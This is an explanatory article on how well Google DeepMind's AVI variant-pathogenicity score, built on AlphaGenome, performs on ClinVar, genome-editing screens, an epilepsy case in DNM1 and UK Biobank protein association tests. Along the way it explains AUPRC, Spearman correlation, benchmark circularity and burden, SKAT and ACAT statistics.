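AVI was trained to distinguish rare variants from common ones, but many rare variants are harmless. To test whether the score also identifies harmful variants, the Atlas team compared it with clinical classifications from ClinVar and with laboratory measurements on cells with edited DNA. AVI ranked first in four of five classes of ClinVar variants and in eight of ten editing experiments. Google DeepMind describes its performance as best-in-class "across many variant pathogenicity and rare disease benchmarks".

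### The ClinVar test

A laboratory that submits a variant to ClinVar normally classifies it as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain, likely benign or benign. Researchers who use ClinVar as a test usually count the first two categories as harmful and the last two as harmless, and leave out variants that are uncertain or on which laboratories disagree. *IsoAlign* (2026), a paper on a different DNA model, applies these rules to SNVs near splice sites, up to six letters into the intron and three into the exon. Its test set has 7,028 harmful variants and 41,535 harmless ones.

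The Atlas team tested AVI separately on protein-altering, synonymous (silent) and intronic variants, and on variants in the two untranslated regions (UTRs). The UTRs lie at the two ends of a gene's RNA and remain after splicing, but the cell does not translate them into protein. The 5′ UTR, at the start, influences how often the cell begins making the protein, and the 3′ UTR, at the end, influences how long the RNA lasts.

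Testing each class separately matters because the share of harmful variants differs so much between classes. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found that these differences inflate the reported accuracy of large AI models. For example, a hypothetical test set contains 1,000 variants that create a stop signal, 950 of them harmful, and 1,000 variants deep in introns, 10 of them harmful. A program that scores every stop variant 1 and every intronic variant 0 cannot distinguish any two variants of the same class, but its auROC on the pooled set is 0.97.

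Results pooled across variant classes can therefore overstate how well a program separates harmful from harmless variants. Goodfire, an AI company, reports an auROC of 0.997 for its own program on 839,000 ClinVar variants. It says the program also beats its competitors within variant classes, which is the more informative comparison.

### Precision, recall and the share of harmful variants

The ClinVar results for AVI use AUPRC, which depends on two quantities. Recall is the share of all harmful variants that a program has found by a certain point in its ranking. Precision is the share of the variants up to that point that really are harmful. Suppose a program ranks ten variants, three of them harmful:

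| Rank | Variant | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 1/3 | 1/1 = 100% |
| 2 | Harmless | 1/3 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 3 | Harmful | 2/3 | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | Harmless | 2/3 | 2/4 = 50% |
| 5 | Harmless | 2/3 | 2/5 = 40% |
| 6 | Harmful | 3/3 | 3/6 = 50% |
| 7–10 | Harmless | 3/3 | Falls to 3/10 = 30% |

A common way to calculate AUPRC is to average the precision at the ranks where a harmful variant appears:

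AUPRC = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.72

Now replace each harmless variant with ten that have the same score. The program is no better or worse at telling a harmful variant from a harmless one, and its auROC remains 0.81. But the second harmful variant now comes after ten harmless ones and the third after thirty:

AUPRC = (1/1 + 2/12 + 3/33) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.42

A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful variants, which is 0.30 in the first set, 0.04 in the second and about 0.14 in the *IsoAlign* set. An AUPRC of 0.50 is therefore poor if half the variants are harmful but excellent if only 1% are.

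The same arithmetic limits what a ClinVar result can say about a patient. Precision at a given cutoff follows from the share of harmful variants:

precision = (recall × share) ÷ [recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share)]

If a program flags 80% of harmful variants and 1% of harmless ones, 93% of the variants it flags in a test set like *IsoAlign*'s would be harmful. In a patient with 70,000 rare variants, one of which causes the disease, the same program would flag about 700 harmless variants, and each flagged variant would have roughly a 0.1% chance of being the cause.

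### Results for each class

Agentpedia gives the following AUPRC values from the Atlas paper:

| Class of SNV | AVI | Next-best score (for 5′ UTR, the leader) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star-V) | +0.32 |
| 3′ UTR | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star-M) | +0.32 |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD v1.7) | +0.22 |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star-V) | +0.04 |
| 5′ UTR | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star-V) | −0.01 |

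GPN-Star-V and GPN-Star-M are versions of GPN-Star that learned from the genomes of vertebrates and of mammals, respectively.

Differences between programs within a row are meaningful because each row tests them on the same variants. Scores in different rows can't be compared this way, since Agentpedia doesn't give the number of variants in each class or the share that are harmful. AVI's 0.90 for protein-altering variants doesn't show that it handles them better than 3′ UTR variants, where it scores 0.50, because a much larger share of the protein-altering variants in ClinVar may be harmful.

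Sample size matters most for the 5′ UTR, where GPN-Star leads by about 0.01 AUPRC. AUPRC averages the precision at each harmful variant, so in a class with 100 of them, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom can change the score by about that much. Unless the class is large, the result is best read as a tie.

Even a tie is a weak result for AVI, given its advantage in the other non-coding classes. One possible reason is that AlphaGenome predicts how much RNA a cell makes but not how much protein the cell makes from that RNA. A variant in the 5′ UTR can create a false start signal ahead of the real one. The cell may then make far less of the protein even if the amount of RNA stays the same. GPN-Star doesn't predict protein production either, but it can still detect that evolution has selected against the change.

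AVI's large lead in the 3′ UTR may similarly come from its input for how the cell ends an RNA copy. Some of the best-known harmful variants in this region disrupt AATAAA, the signal for where the copy should end, and several of those cause thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder.

AVI's advantage among intronic and synonymous variants probably comes mostly from splicing, because most known harmful variants in these classes act by affecting it. The next-best scores are all general-purpose, which suggests that the comparison did not include specialised splicing programs. Those programs might have come closer to AVI, since Pangolin nearly matched AlphaGenome in the earlier splicing benchmarks. A laboratory that already uses a good splicing program would therefore probably gain less from AVI than the table suggests.

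Variant location could also inflate the intronic result. Harmful intronic variants in ClinVar tend to lie near splice sites, while harmless ones can lie anywhere in an intron. A program could therefore score well by rating variants near exons as more harmful, even if it couldn't distinguish those that disrupt splicing. JARVIS had a comparable problem with distance from genes. Comparing AVI with other programs on variants matched by distance from the nearest splice site would show how much of its lead remains.

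### Measurements from edited cells

The second test uses saturation genome editing, in which researchers introduce each possible SNV into a stretch of a gene in living cells and measure its effect. *An Atlas of Variant Effects to understand the genome at nucleotide resolution* proposes extending multiplexed assays, including this one, to every gene.

Researchers usually choose a gene that the cells need to survive. They cut it with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and supply a mixture of DNA templates, each with one letter changed. As the cells repair the cut, many of them copy a template into the chromosome. Most cells end up with one variant, and together the cells carry nearly all the variants. Many experiments use cells with only one copy of each chromosome, so that a healthy second copy cannot mask a variant's harmful effect.

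The cells then grow for a week or two. Those with a harmful variant die or multiply slowly, so the variant becomes rarer. Sequencing the population at the start and the end gives a score for each variant:

measured effect = log₂(share of cells at the end ÷ share of cells at the start)

If a variant falls from 0.1% of the cells to 0.0125%, its score is log₂(1/8) = −3. A harmless variant stays near 0.

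Because the change is in the cell's own chromosome, the experiment can detect disrupted splicing as well as damage to the protein. Experiments that put an already spliced copy of the gene into cells would not detect splicing effects.

The Atlas team compared each program's scores with the measured effects using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the variants:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

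Here n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's predicted and measured ranks. Suppose a program ranks five variants correctly except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four variants are then off by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

According to Switzerland Omics, AVI had the highest correlation in eight of ten held-out screens, which are experiments the team did not use to develop the score. If AVI had only one rival and it was equally good, AVI would lead in eight or more of the ten screens by chance about 5% of the time. With several equally good rivals, this would be much less likely. However, Switzerland Omics does not report the correlations themselves, so AVI's lead in each screen could be large or negligible.

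A high correlation also wouldn't prove that AVI can grade harmful variants by severity. In a typical screen, many variants have almost no effect and a smaller group is severely damaging. A score can have a high correlation because it separates these groups, even if it ranks variants within each group almost at random.

Genome-editing screens mostly cover exons and the few letters of intron next to them, where AlphaMissense, the stop-signal flags and the splicing prediction all provide useful information. These screens rarely cover distant enhancers. Cell survival in a dish is also an incomplete measure of harm, because a variant that disturbs a gene only in neurons may not affect the cells in the experiment.

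### Shared evidence in ClinVar

When a program agrees with ClinVar, one reason can be that both relied on the same evidence. Laboratories generally classify variants under rules from two American professional bodies, known as the ACMG/AMP rules, which assign a code to each piece of evidence and combine the codes into a verdict. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a simplified version of the task. The agents must classify ClinVar variants by looking up their effect on the gene, their frequency in gnomAD and their CADD score. AVI also uses much of this information:

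| Evidence that laboratories use | Role in AVI |
|---|---|
| Allele frequency | Determines the training labels |
| Conservation | Two inputs |
| Stop signals, shifted reading frames and lost start signals | Inputs from the Variant Effect Predictor |
| Older prediction programs | None directly, but many rely on the same conservation data |
| Family studies, laboratory experiments and patients' symptoms | None |

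*Rare endocannabinoid system variants identified by whole-exome sequencing and structural modeling*, a study of adults with severe obesity, lists a variant in the gene *FAAH* that replaces the amino acid arginine with proline. Its classification depends on two evidence codes, PP3 and PM2. PP3 means that programs predict that the variant is harmful, and PM2 means that it is absent from population databases or very rare in them. AlphaMissense gives the variant a score of 0.884.

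These two codes were only enough to classify the variant as "uncertain", so it would not be included in a ClinVar test. But the same codes count towards firm classifications when combined with other evidence. AVI would probably give such a variant a high score for the same reasons, and its agreement with ClinVar would then look like independent confirmation.

Frequency can also be evidence that a variant is harmless. The study lists another *FAAH* variant, in the 5′ UTR, that appears on about 0.3–0.5% of chromosomes in gnomAD. It was classified as "likely benign", partly because healthy adults carry it. At that frequency, it would almost certainly have the "proxy neutral" label in AVI's training data as well.

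Under the ACMG/AMP rules, a frequency above 5% is normally enough on its own to classify a variant as benign. For such variants, the ClinVar label and the AVI training label are both based on the variant being common. A test with many common benign variants therefore mainly checks whether AVI learned the task it was trained on. In the dbNSFP comparison, even the best programs were much better at separating harmful variants from common benign ones than from very rare benign ones.

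Training on frequency has advantages over training on ClinVar. AVI cannot learn laboratories' classifications or their habits, such as a tendency to call silent variants harmless without checking the RNA. The training set is also much larger than ClinVar's collection of harmful non-coding variants. Agentpedia concludes that ClinVar is a fair test because it differs partly from the training data. Switzerland Omics also welcomes the choice of training labels but cautions that some circularity could remain even after removing variants shared by the training and test data. The two views are compatible because allele frequency influences both the training labels and ClinVar's labels, although they come from different sources.

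AlphaMissense also links AVI to ClinVar indirectly. Its developers used some ClinVar variants to choose the model's settings, although they did not train it on ClinVar's labels. Any advantage this gave AlphaMissense on ClinVar carries over to AVI, but only for missense variants.

Bias in which variants laboratories classify as pathogenic is harder to correct. A non-coding variant enters ClinVar as "pathogenic" only if someone noticed it and could explain how it causes disease. Researchers have much better tools for recognising disrupted splicing than broken enhancers, so splicing variants are probably overrepresented. A high AUPRC on ClinVar's intronic variants is therefore only weak evidence that the AVI score can identify harmful variants in enhancers inside introns.

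The genome-editing test is much less exposed to circularity than the other test, because a cell's survival doesn't depend on what laboratories believe about a variant, how common it is or whether mice have the same DNA letter. Conservation can still help AVI predict survival, but only because it contains real information about the gene. The genome-editing test is also narrower, covering a small number of genes and hardly any regulatory DNA.

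### How much AlphaGenome contributes

AVI combines several kinds of evidence, and its success could come from any of them. Researchers could test this directly with an ablation, retraining the model without some of its inputs and measuring how much worse it gets. The most useful version would keep only conservation, AlphaMissense and the protein flags. Neither Agentpedia nor Switzerland Omics reports such a comparison. Feature attributions can't replace it because they describe how the finished model uses its inputs, whereas a model trained without AlphaGenome's inputs might recover some of the same information from conservation.

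The ClinVar results allow a rough estimate of how much AlphaGenome contributes to AVI for non-coding SNVs, where the only informative inputs are AlphaGenome's ten and the two conservation scores. GPN-Star, which also draws on evolution and is more sophisticated than either conservation score, reaches only 0.44 in introns, so the conservation scores alone are unlikely to reach AVI's 0.76. Most of the 0.32 difference must therefore come from AlphaGenome, although AVI's training on human allele frequencies, which GPN-Star doesn't use, may account for some of it.

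In the 5′ UTR, AlphaGenome's ten inputs bring no advantage over GPN-Star. For protein-altering variants, AVI leads by 0.04, a small margin that Agentpedia attributes to AlphaMissense and conservation already supplying most of the signal. Results for protein-altering variants alone therefore provide little evidence that AlphaGenome's contribution matters.

For splicing alone, AVI does not appear to improve on AlphaGenome, which is only slightly better than older programs. In the Atlas team's laboratory test of 796 variants in the gene *DNM1*, AlphaGenome's splicing score and the splicing part of AVI tied for first place with an AUPRC of 0.943, but SpliceAI (0.940) and Pangolin (0.939) were almost as good. AVI's main benefit over these programs is that it also covers damage to proteins, RNA endings and regulatory DNA, so a user can rank all of a patient's variants in one list.

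### Tests by other groups

No independent benchmark of AVI appears to have come out by early December 2026. Dutta and colleagues looked up a single variant and did not use its AVI score in their analysis, so their study provides no evidence about the score's accuracy.

An independent benchmark would be most valuable for ordinary non-coding variants, which laboratories seldom classify. *HiFIseek*, a study of mutations in cancer, compared several older impact scores on 10,000 randomly chosen non-coding mutations and found little agreement between them. Some disagreement is expected, because most random mutations probably do nothing, so how the scores rank them hardly matters. But the disagreement also means that the choice of score can determine which mutations look important, and ClinVar has too few firm classifications of non-coding variants to show which score is right.

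Switzerland Omics proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would select variants of uncertain significance in advance, covering several predicted mechanisms, and introduce them into suitable cells or organoids (small lab-grown tissues). They would then compare the measured changes with the stored predictions, including their direction, size and cell type. Because the predictions are already published, nobody could adjust them after seeing the results. This would mainly test AlphaGenome's effect scores. To test AVI as well, the researchers would need to include variants with low AVI scores and check that they have smaller effects.

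ClinVar could provide a cheaper test over time, because its record for a variant can change, as *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (2026) points out. Variants that were uncertain when the Atlas came out and later receive a firm classification would form a new test set whose answers nobody knew when Google DeepMind fixed the scores. Google DeepMind forbids using Atlas scores for clinical decisions. If laboratories comply, AVI will not influence the new classifications, although allele frequency and older programs still will.

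## A missed cause of epilepsy in the DNM1 gene

Rare diseases together affect about one person in twenty, and more than half of the people suspected of having one lack a genetic diagnosis. These figures come from *GREGoR*, an overview of the Genomics Research to Elucidate the Genetics of Rare Diseases Consortium. The consortium studies cases that ordinary testing has not solved, and in most of its families, sequencing the exome (the protein-coding parts of the genome) had not revealed a cause. Its latest data release covers 12,292 people in 5,029 families, according to *Building an Interoperable Rare Disease Multi-omic Resource*.

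Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute had access to the Atlas before its release. Working with GREGoR, they and their colleagues used the AVI score to look for disease-causing variants that earlier searches had missed.

### Returning to unsolved cases

A case can become solvable without a new sample from the patient, because software improves and researchers link more genes to diseases. Nguyen, Lachgar-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Yield of Comprehensive Reanalysis After Nondiagnostic Short-Read Genome Sequencing in Infants*, measured how often this happens in unexplained epilepsy. Genome sequencing had led to a diagnosis for 136 of 312 infants at hospitals in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The researchers re-examined the data of the other 176, typically about 15 months later, and diagnosed nine of them (5.1%).

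The researchers started with variants that the original laboratory had reported as uncertain. They then searched 1,112 genes linked to epilepsy, followed by the rest of the genome. Finally, they looked for variants that routine testing tends to skip, such as large rearrangements and mutations present in only some of a child's cells. For 163 of the 176 infants, they also had DNA from both parents, which showed which variants were new in the child.

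A better variant score would have helped with only some of the nine diagnoses. Two were caused by large rearrangements and one by a three-letter sequence repeated more than 100 times, which the Atlas does not cover. In another infant, the first laboratory had reported the right variant, but researchers did not yet know that its gene, *HECTD1*, could cause a disorder of brain development. Only two of the ten variants behind the nine diagnoses were SNVs in non-coding DNA, where the Atlas has most to add, and one of those was in *DNM1*.

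### Known causes among the top 50 candidates

The Atlas paper includes a test on GREGoR patients whose disease-causing variant was already known. Kahn reports that AVI ranked this variant among the patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CADD.

Kahn doesn't give the number of patients, but if both percentages describe the same patients, there were at least 88. In a group of 88, AVI would have succeeded for 26 and CADD for 11. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two scores had succeeded in entirely different patients, equally good scores would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time.

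For the other 70% of patients, the cause was further down the list or had dropped out before the ranking. Finding no cause in the top 50 is therefore weak evidence that a patient's disease has no genetic cause. A cutoff of 50 is strict for a whole genome. If a patient has 70,000 rare variants with the same distribution of scores as all possible SNVs, the top 50 would have AVI scores above about 31. A variant that scores 25 would rank around 220th on the patient's list, even though it is in the top 0.3% of all possible SNVs.

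AVI also takes no account of the patient's symptoms. A rare variant that destroys a gene for hearing can outrank the real cause of a child's seizures. Other programs combine symptoms with genetic data. Exomiser, for example, uses a variant's frequency, predicted harm and inheritance, along with how well the patient's features match those known for the gene, as *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* explains. In a competition described by Stenton (2024), teams received both DNA data and descriptions of symptoms, and the best methods put the cause among the top five candidates in up to 13 of 14 solved families. Some teams also reviewed variants by hand. The competition and the AVI test used different patients and rules, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AVI would be more useful as one input to such a program than as the whole ranking.

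The outcome also depends heavily on which variants the researchers remove before ranking, and Kahn does not describe the filters. If the team had limited each list to the 57 or so new SNVs that a child typically has, even a random order would have put the cause in the top 50 almost 90% of the time. Most of the lists must therefore have been much longer. A laboratory with both parents' DNA could rank only the child's new mutations. It could then do far better than 29.5% when the cause is a new mutation, as it was in five of Nguyen and colleagues' nine diagnoses, but it would miss a cause that the child inherited.

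Solved cases may also be easier than unsolved ones, because the test includes only variants that someone had already identified with the methods of the time. AVI's success rate on GREGoR's remaining patients could well be lower. Kahn says the Broad researchers re-examined "several unsolved cases" but describes only one success, which is too little to estimate a rate.

### The variant in *DNM1*

The successful case was a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, severe epilepsy accompanied by delayed or declining development. AVI led the researchers to a variant in *DNM1*, a gene already associated with this condition.

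*DNM1* carries the instructions for dynamin 1, a protein that neurons need to signal to each other. A neuron releases its chemical signals from vesicles, tiny bubbles of membrane, and then recovers the membrane to make new ones. Dynamin 1 pinches off the new vesicles. If this recycling fails, signalling chemicals can build up between neurons and make them overactive, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Pre- and Post-Synaptic Pediatric Disorders with Epilepsy*. Disease-causing *DNM1* mutations are usually new in the child rather than inherited. In *DNM1 encephalopathy* (2017), von Spiczak, Helbig and colleagues reviewed 21 patients, 19 of whom had a new mutation.

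Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's AVI score. The AlphaGenome predictions behind that figure indicated that the variant creates a false splice site in a form of the gene's RNA found in the brain, which would lengthen the protein by 13 amino acids.

Nguyen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same DNA change, and their account shows where the 13 comes from. Cells splice *DNM1* RNA in more than one way, and two versions that are abundant in the brain contain a segment called exon 10a. The variant changes a G to an A 41 letters before that segment. On the standard version of the gene, which lacks exon 10a, the same variant lies 1,605 letters into an intron, where it looks much less interesting.

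Introns almost always end in the letters AG. The new A is followed by a G, so the variant creates an AG ahead of the real one. If the cell ends the intron there, the letters between the false AG and exon 10a stay in the RNA:

41 letters − 2 letters of the false AG = 39 letters = 13 codons

Because 39 is a multiple of three, the cell still reads the codons that follow correctly. It makes a complete protein with an extra piece inside, which can do more damage than making no protein from that copy of the gene. Dynamin 1 molecules join into rings around the neck of a vesicle, so abnormal molecules can interfere with normal ones.

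Researchers had also repeatedly found a similar variant nearby, a change from G to A eight letters before exon 10a, in people with this kind of epilepsy. By the same calculation, it would add two amino acids at the same place in the protein.

Earlier RNA sequencing of the patient's blood had been inconclusive because blood cells make very little RNA that contains this segment. RNA sequencing reads short fragments, and researchers count how many show each way of joining the exons. By contrast, blood from another infant in Nguyen and colleagues' study, who had a variant in the gene *UFC1*, yielded 334 informative fragments, and 113 of them lacked an exon that should have been there. If blood had yielded only two or three fragments from the relevant part of *DNM1*, normal splicing in all of them would have proved very little. Brain tissue would give a clearer answer, but doctors can rarely take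 it from a living patient for this test.

### Testing the surrounding DNA

The researchers followed up the prediction by screening the DNA around the variant. They tested 796 variants across 265 positions in five cell lines and measured how often the cells used alternative splice sites. Each position allows three single-letter changes, so the screen was large enough to include all 795.

The experiment confirmed the false splice site and, according to Google DeepMind, found nearby variants with similar effects. If one of these variants appears in another child, the laboratory will already have evidence that it disrupts splicing.

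On these variants, AlphaGenome had an AUPRC of 0.943, SpliceAI 0.940 and Pangolin 0.939, differences too small to establish that one program is better. All three did very well, but they may not do as well on other variants. In the earlier experiment on 27,733 variants, AlphaGenome scored only 0.51 and Pangolin 0.54, although part of that gap may come from different shares of splice-disrupting variants in the two sets.

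A screen of one short region also cannot show how many false alarms a program would raise across a patient's genome. For this region, it was already known that the gene mattered and that splicing was the likely problem, whereas the Broad researchers originally had to notice one variant among tens of thousands.

### Whether the older tools would have found it

SpliceAI does identify the variant that Nguyen and colleagues describe, and rates the false splice site as stronger than the real one. Nguyen and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, seven months before the Atlas came out. It reported the brain-specific exon, the 13 amino acids, laboratory confirmation and the variant's reclassification as "likely pathogenic".

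Their patient was a boy whose seizures began when he was about four months old and did not respond to drugs. He also had weak muscle tone and delayed development. Neither Google DeepMind nor Kahn says whether he is the patient in the Atlas study, but the DNA change seems to be the same. Switzerland Omics's example of a variant in the Atlas paper is on chromosome 9 and is also a change from G to A within *DNM1*.

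Google DeepMind writes that previous research had overlooked the variant in the case it describes. In the boy's case, the first laboratory had found the variant and listed it as uncertain. The laboratory also knew that neither parent had it, which leaves only a few dozen candidates in a whole genome. It lacked evidence that the false splice site was active in his cells. Nguyen and colleagues found that evidence in fibroblasts, which doctors can grow from a small skin sample. They made DNA copies of the RNA in these cells, sequenced them and found the abnormal splicing. Its presence in skin cells also means that the affected form of the gene is not strictly limited to the brain, although Kahn describes it that way.

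Older methods had already led to similar discoveries. In the competition that Stenton describes, one team's candidate was an indel deep inside an intron, and RNA sequencing then showed that it disrupted splicing.

A laboratory that ran SpliceAI on every rare variant within the patient's genes would therefore probably have noticed the *DNM1* variant. But laboratories don't always do this, especially if they start with coding variants or with the standard version of each gene. Because AVI ranks all kinds of variant together, it can highlight a variant like this for someone who wasn't looking for a splicing problem. The case is weak evidence for the more ambitious claim that AlphaGenome recognises disease-causing variants that earlier programs cannot. Better evidence would be a variant that disrupts an enhancer, which SpliceAI cannot score.

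### From a prediction to a diagnosis

Google DeepMind describes the prediction as "crucial supporting evidence" in solving the case, but a prediction alone does not justify a diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* recommends using predictions for non-coding DNA to choose variants for further investigation, not to establish that they cause disease. For the *DNM1* variant, the prediction identified a gene that fitted the symptoms, suggested an experiment that could prove the prediction wrong, and helped explain why the blood test had been unclear.

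The researchers can test whether cells use the false splice site in either edited cells or the patient's own cells. With edited cells, they can compare DNA that differs by only one letter, and one experiment can cover hundreds of variants. A patient's cells have the variant in its natural setting, with the rest of that person's DNA, but they may come from the wrong tissue.

A third option is to insert a short piece of the gene into cells in a dish. *The Usefulness of a Targeted Next Generation Sequencing Gene Panel* used this method to test a deletion near a splice site in *SCN1A*, another epilepsy gene. The normal piece produced RNA of 532 letters. The piece with the deletion produced RNA of 262 letters, the same length the carrier DNA produces on its own, so the cells had left out the inserted exon.

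None of these experiments proves that abnormal splicing causes seizures, so laboratories also need evidence from people. The *SCN1A* deletion, for example, was classified as pathogenic partly because it was new in a patient with the typical features of Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that this gene is known to cause. For the boy with the *DNM1* variant, the supporting evidence was that the variant was new, his symptoms fitted the gene, and people with similar epilepsy had a nearby variant that also affects exon 10a.

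Reclassifying a variant means combining all this evidence under the ACMG/AMP rules. "Likely pathogenic" conventionally means at least 90% certainty that a variant causes disease, and doctors can usually act on it. An "uncertain" classification normally leaves the family without an answer. The classification applies only to the variant, so the doctor still has to decide whether the variant explains the patient's illness.

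Another child in Nguyen and colleagues' study shows why this last step is necessary. The first laboratory found a pathogenic variant in *SLC6A5*, but the disorder linked to this gene requires two faulty copies, and the girl had only one. As she grew older, she developed symptoms that didn't fit the disorder. The researchers later found two variants in another gene, *TARS2*. Both were still formally classified as uncertain, but her symptoms and tests on her cells convinced the experts that these variants were the cause.

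Where possible, accredited laboratories confirmed such findings before the hospitals told families. The researchers judged all nine new diagnoses to be clinically useful. For example, a diagnosis can help doctors advise parents about future children. If a *DNM1* mutation is new in a child, the risk for a brother or sister is usually low but not zero. Two of the 21 patients whom von Spiczak and colleagues reviewed were siblings who had inherited the same mutation from a parent who had it in only some cells.

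## Finding rare regulatory variants in UK Biobank

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, used the Atlas to study how rare non-coding variants affect the general population. His data came from UK Biobank, which has sequenced the whole genomes of about 490,000 British volunteers and measured blood proteins in about 54,000 of them. Many earlier studies of rare variants covered only the exome, so they missed nearly all non-coding variants. When Hawkes used the Atlas to choose which variants to test, he found 22% more associations between groups of rare non-coding variants and protein levels.

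### Why researchers test rare variants in groups

Researchers can detect that a common variant lowers the level of a protein in the blood by comparing thousands of carriers with thousands of non-carriers. A variant with an allele frequency below 0.1% has at most 108 copies in a sample of 54,189 people, and most such variants have only a few. Protein levels vary for many other reasons, so the average level in a few carriers is unreliable.

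Geneticists usually express the effect in standard deviations (SD), which describe how much the level normally varies between people. If nearly everyone in the sample is a non-carrier, the uncertainty of the carriers' average is roughly:

standard error ≈ 1 SD ÷ √(number of carriers)

Dividing the difference between carriers and non-carriers by this standard error gives a z-score. By chance alone, z is above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time. That is far too often for a study that runs millions of tests. Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants*, ran 123 million tests on groups of non-coding variants. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the usual 5% by the number of tests:

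0.05 ÷ 123 million ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

A result passes this threshold if its P value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. That requires a z-score of about 6.25 in either direction. To reach it, a variant with five carriers would need an effect of 2.8 SD and a variant with one carrier would need 6.25 SD, and few variants have effects that large.

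An aggregate test gets around this by testing whether all the rare variants in a region, such as the DNA in front of a gene, are jointly associated with the trait. Twenty variants with five carriers each give 100 carriers, enough to detect an average effect of 0.63 SD.

The difficulty is that most rare variants in a region probably do nothing. Their carriers have normal protein levels on average, which dilutes the signal:

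z ≈ (carriers of active variants × effect) ÷ √(all carriers)

Suppose 400 people carry a rare variant in a region, but only 16 have one that affects the protein's level, lowering it by 1.5 SD. The z-score has a magnitude of 16 × 1.5 ÷ √400 = 1.2, and one at least that large occurs by chance 23% of the time. If the researchers could leave out the other 384 people's variants, the magnitude would be 16 × 1.5 ÷ √16 = 6, which occurs by chance about twice in a billion tests.

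A filter can help even if it is far from perfect. It multiplies the z-score by:

share of active carriers kept ÷ √(share of all carriers kept)

For a filter that keeps 1% of all carriers, the denominator of this fraction is 0.1, so the filter strengthens the signal as long as it keeps more than 10% of the people with active variants. If it kept 30% of them, the z-score would triple. A filter can therefore lead to many new discoveries even if it misses most of the active variants.

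A mask is a rule for choosing which variants to include in a test. In coding DNA, an obvious mask is all the variants that create a stop signal in a particular gene. Non-coding DNA has no such natural grouping. *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals* (Hawkes, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024), a study of height, grouped variants in regulatory regions largely by whether they were near a gene, between genes or deep inside an intron. Location shows little about whether a particular letter matters, so masks like these include many harmless variants.

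### Burden tests, SKAT and ACAT

Hawkes used three types of aggregate test, which suit different patterns of effects. They all start by checking whether the carriers of each variant have higher or lower protein levels than expected:

Sⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ × (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Here Gᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that person i has, yᵢ is the person's measured protein level, and ŷᵢ is the level expected from factors such as age and sex. If the carriers of a variant have lower levels than expected, Sⱼ is negative.

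A burden test adds these numbers together, usually with a weight wⱼ for each variant, and then squares the total:

burden statistic = (Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ)²

This amounts to counting each person's rare variants in the region and testing whether protein levels rise or fall with the count. It works best when most variants act in the same direction. If half raise the protein level and half lower it, their effects cancel out.

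SKAT, the sequence kernel association test, squares the numbers before adding them, so variants with opposite effects do not cancel:

SKAT statistic = Σⱼ wⱼ²Sⱼ²

SKAT is useful for non-coding DNA because variants there can act in either direction. In the 2025 protein study, rare non-coding variants were almost as likely to raise a protein's level as to lower it, whereas damage to a gene's coding sequence usually lowers it. SKAT is less sensitive than a burden test when all the variants act in the same direction.

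ACAT, the aggregated Cauchy association test, suits groups in which only a few variants have an effect. One version, ACAT-V, calculates a P value pⱼ for each variant and combines them:

T = Σⱼ wⱼ tan[(0.5 − pⱼ) × π] ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ

combined P value = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

With equal weights, a P value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, a P value of 0.01 adds about 32, and a P value of one in a million adds about 318,000. One very strong result can therefore outweigh hundreds of unremarkable ones. Variants with only a few copies don't give reliable individual P values, so ACAT-V first pools them in a burden test. A second version, ACAT-O, combines the P values from the burden test, SKAT and ACAT-V, so researchers don't have to guess the pattern in advance.

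The following invented example has four variants with equal weights and equal numbers of carriers:

| z-scores of the four variants | Burden P value | SKAT P value | ACAT-V P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| −2, +2, −2, +2 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| −5, +0.67, −0.67, +0.67 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 0.000002 |

### Protein levels in up to 54,189 people

Blood proteins are a good first test of the Atlas. A protein's level depends fairly directly on its gene's activity, so a single regulatory variant can have a large effect. Researchers also know which gene encodes each protein, so if variants near that gene are associated with the protein's level, it is usually clear which gene they act on.

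According to Switzerland Omics, the analysis covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants and included only variants with a frequency below 0.1%. Hawkes took conventional groups of non-coding variants and kept only the variants in the top 1% of either AlphaGenome's predictions or AVI. He then ran burden, SKAT, ACAT-V and ACAT-O tests on the filtered groups.

He used REGENIE, a program for association studies with very large samples. It first estimates how much of each person's protein level their common variants explain, then adjusts for this when it tests the rare ones. This makes false associations due to family relationships among the participants less likely.

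These tests are less circular than the ClinVar comparison. AVI was trained on allele frequencies, but every variant here is rare, and neither AVI nor AlphaGenome was trained on UK Biobank's protein levels. Any association between those levels and the variants AVI scores highest therefore can't be explained by the answers being in the training data.

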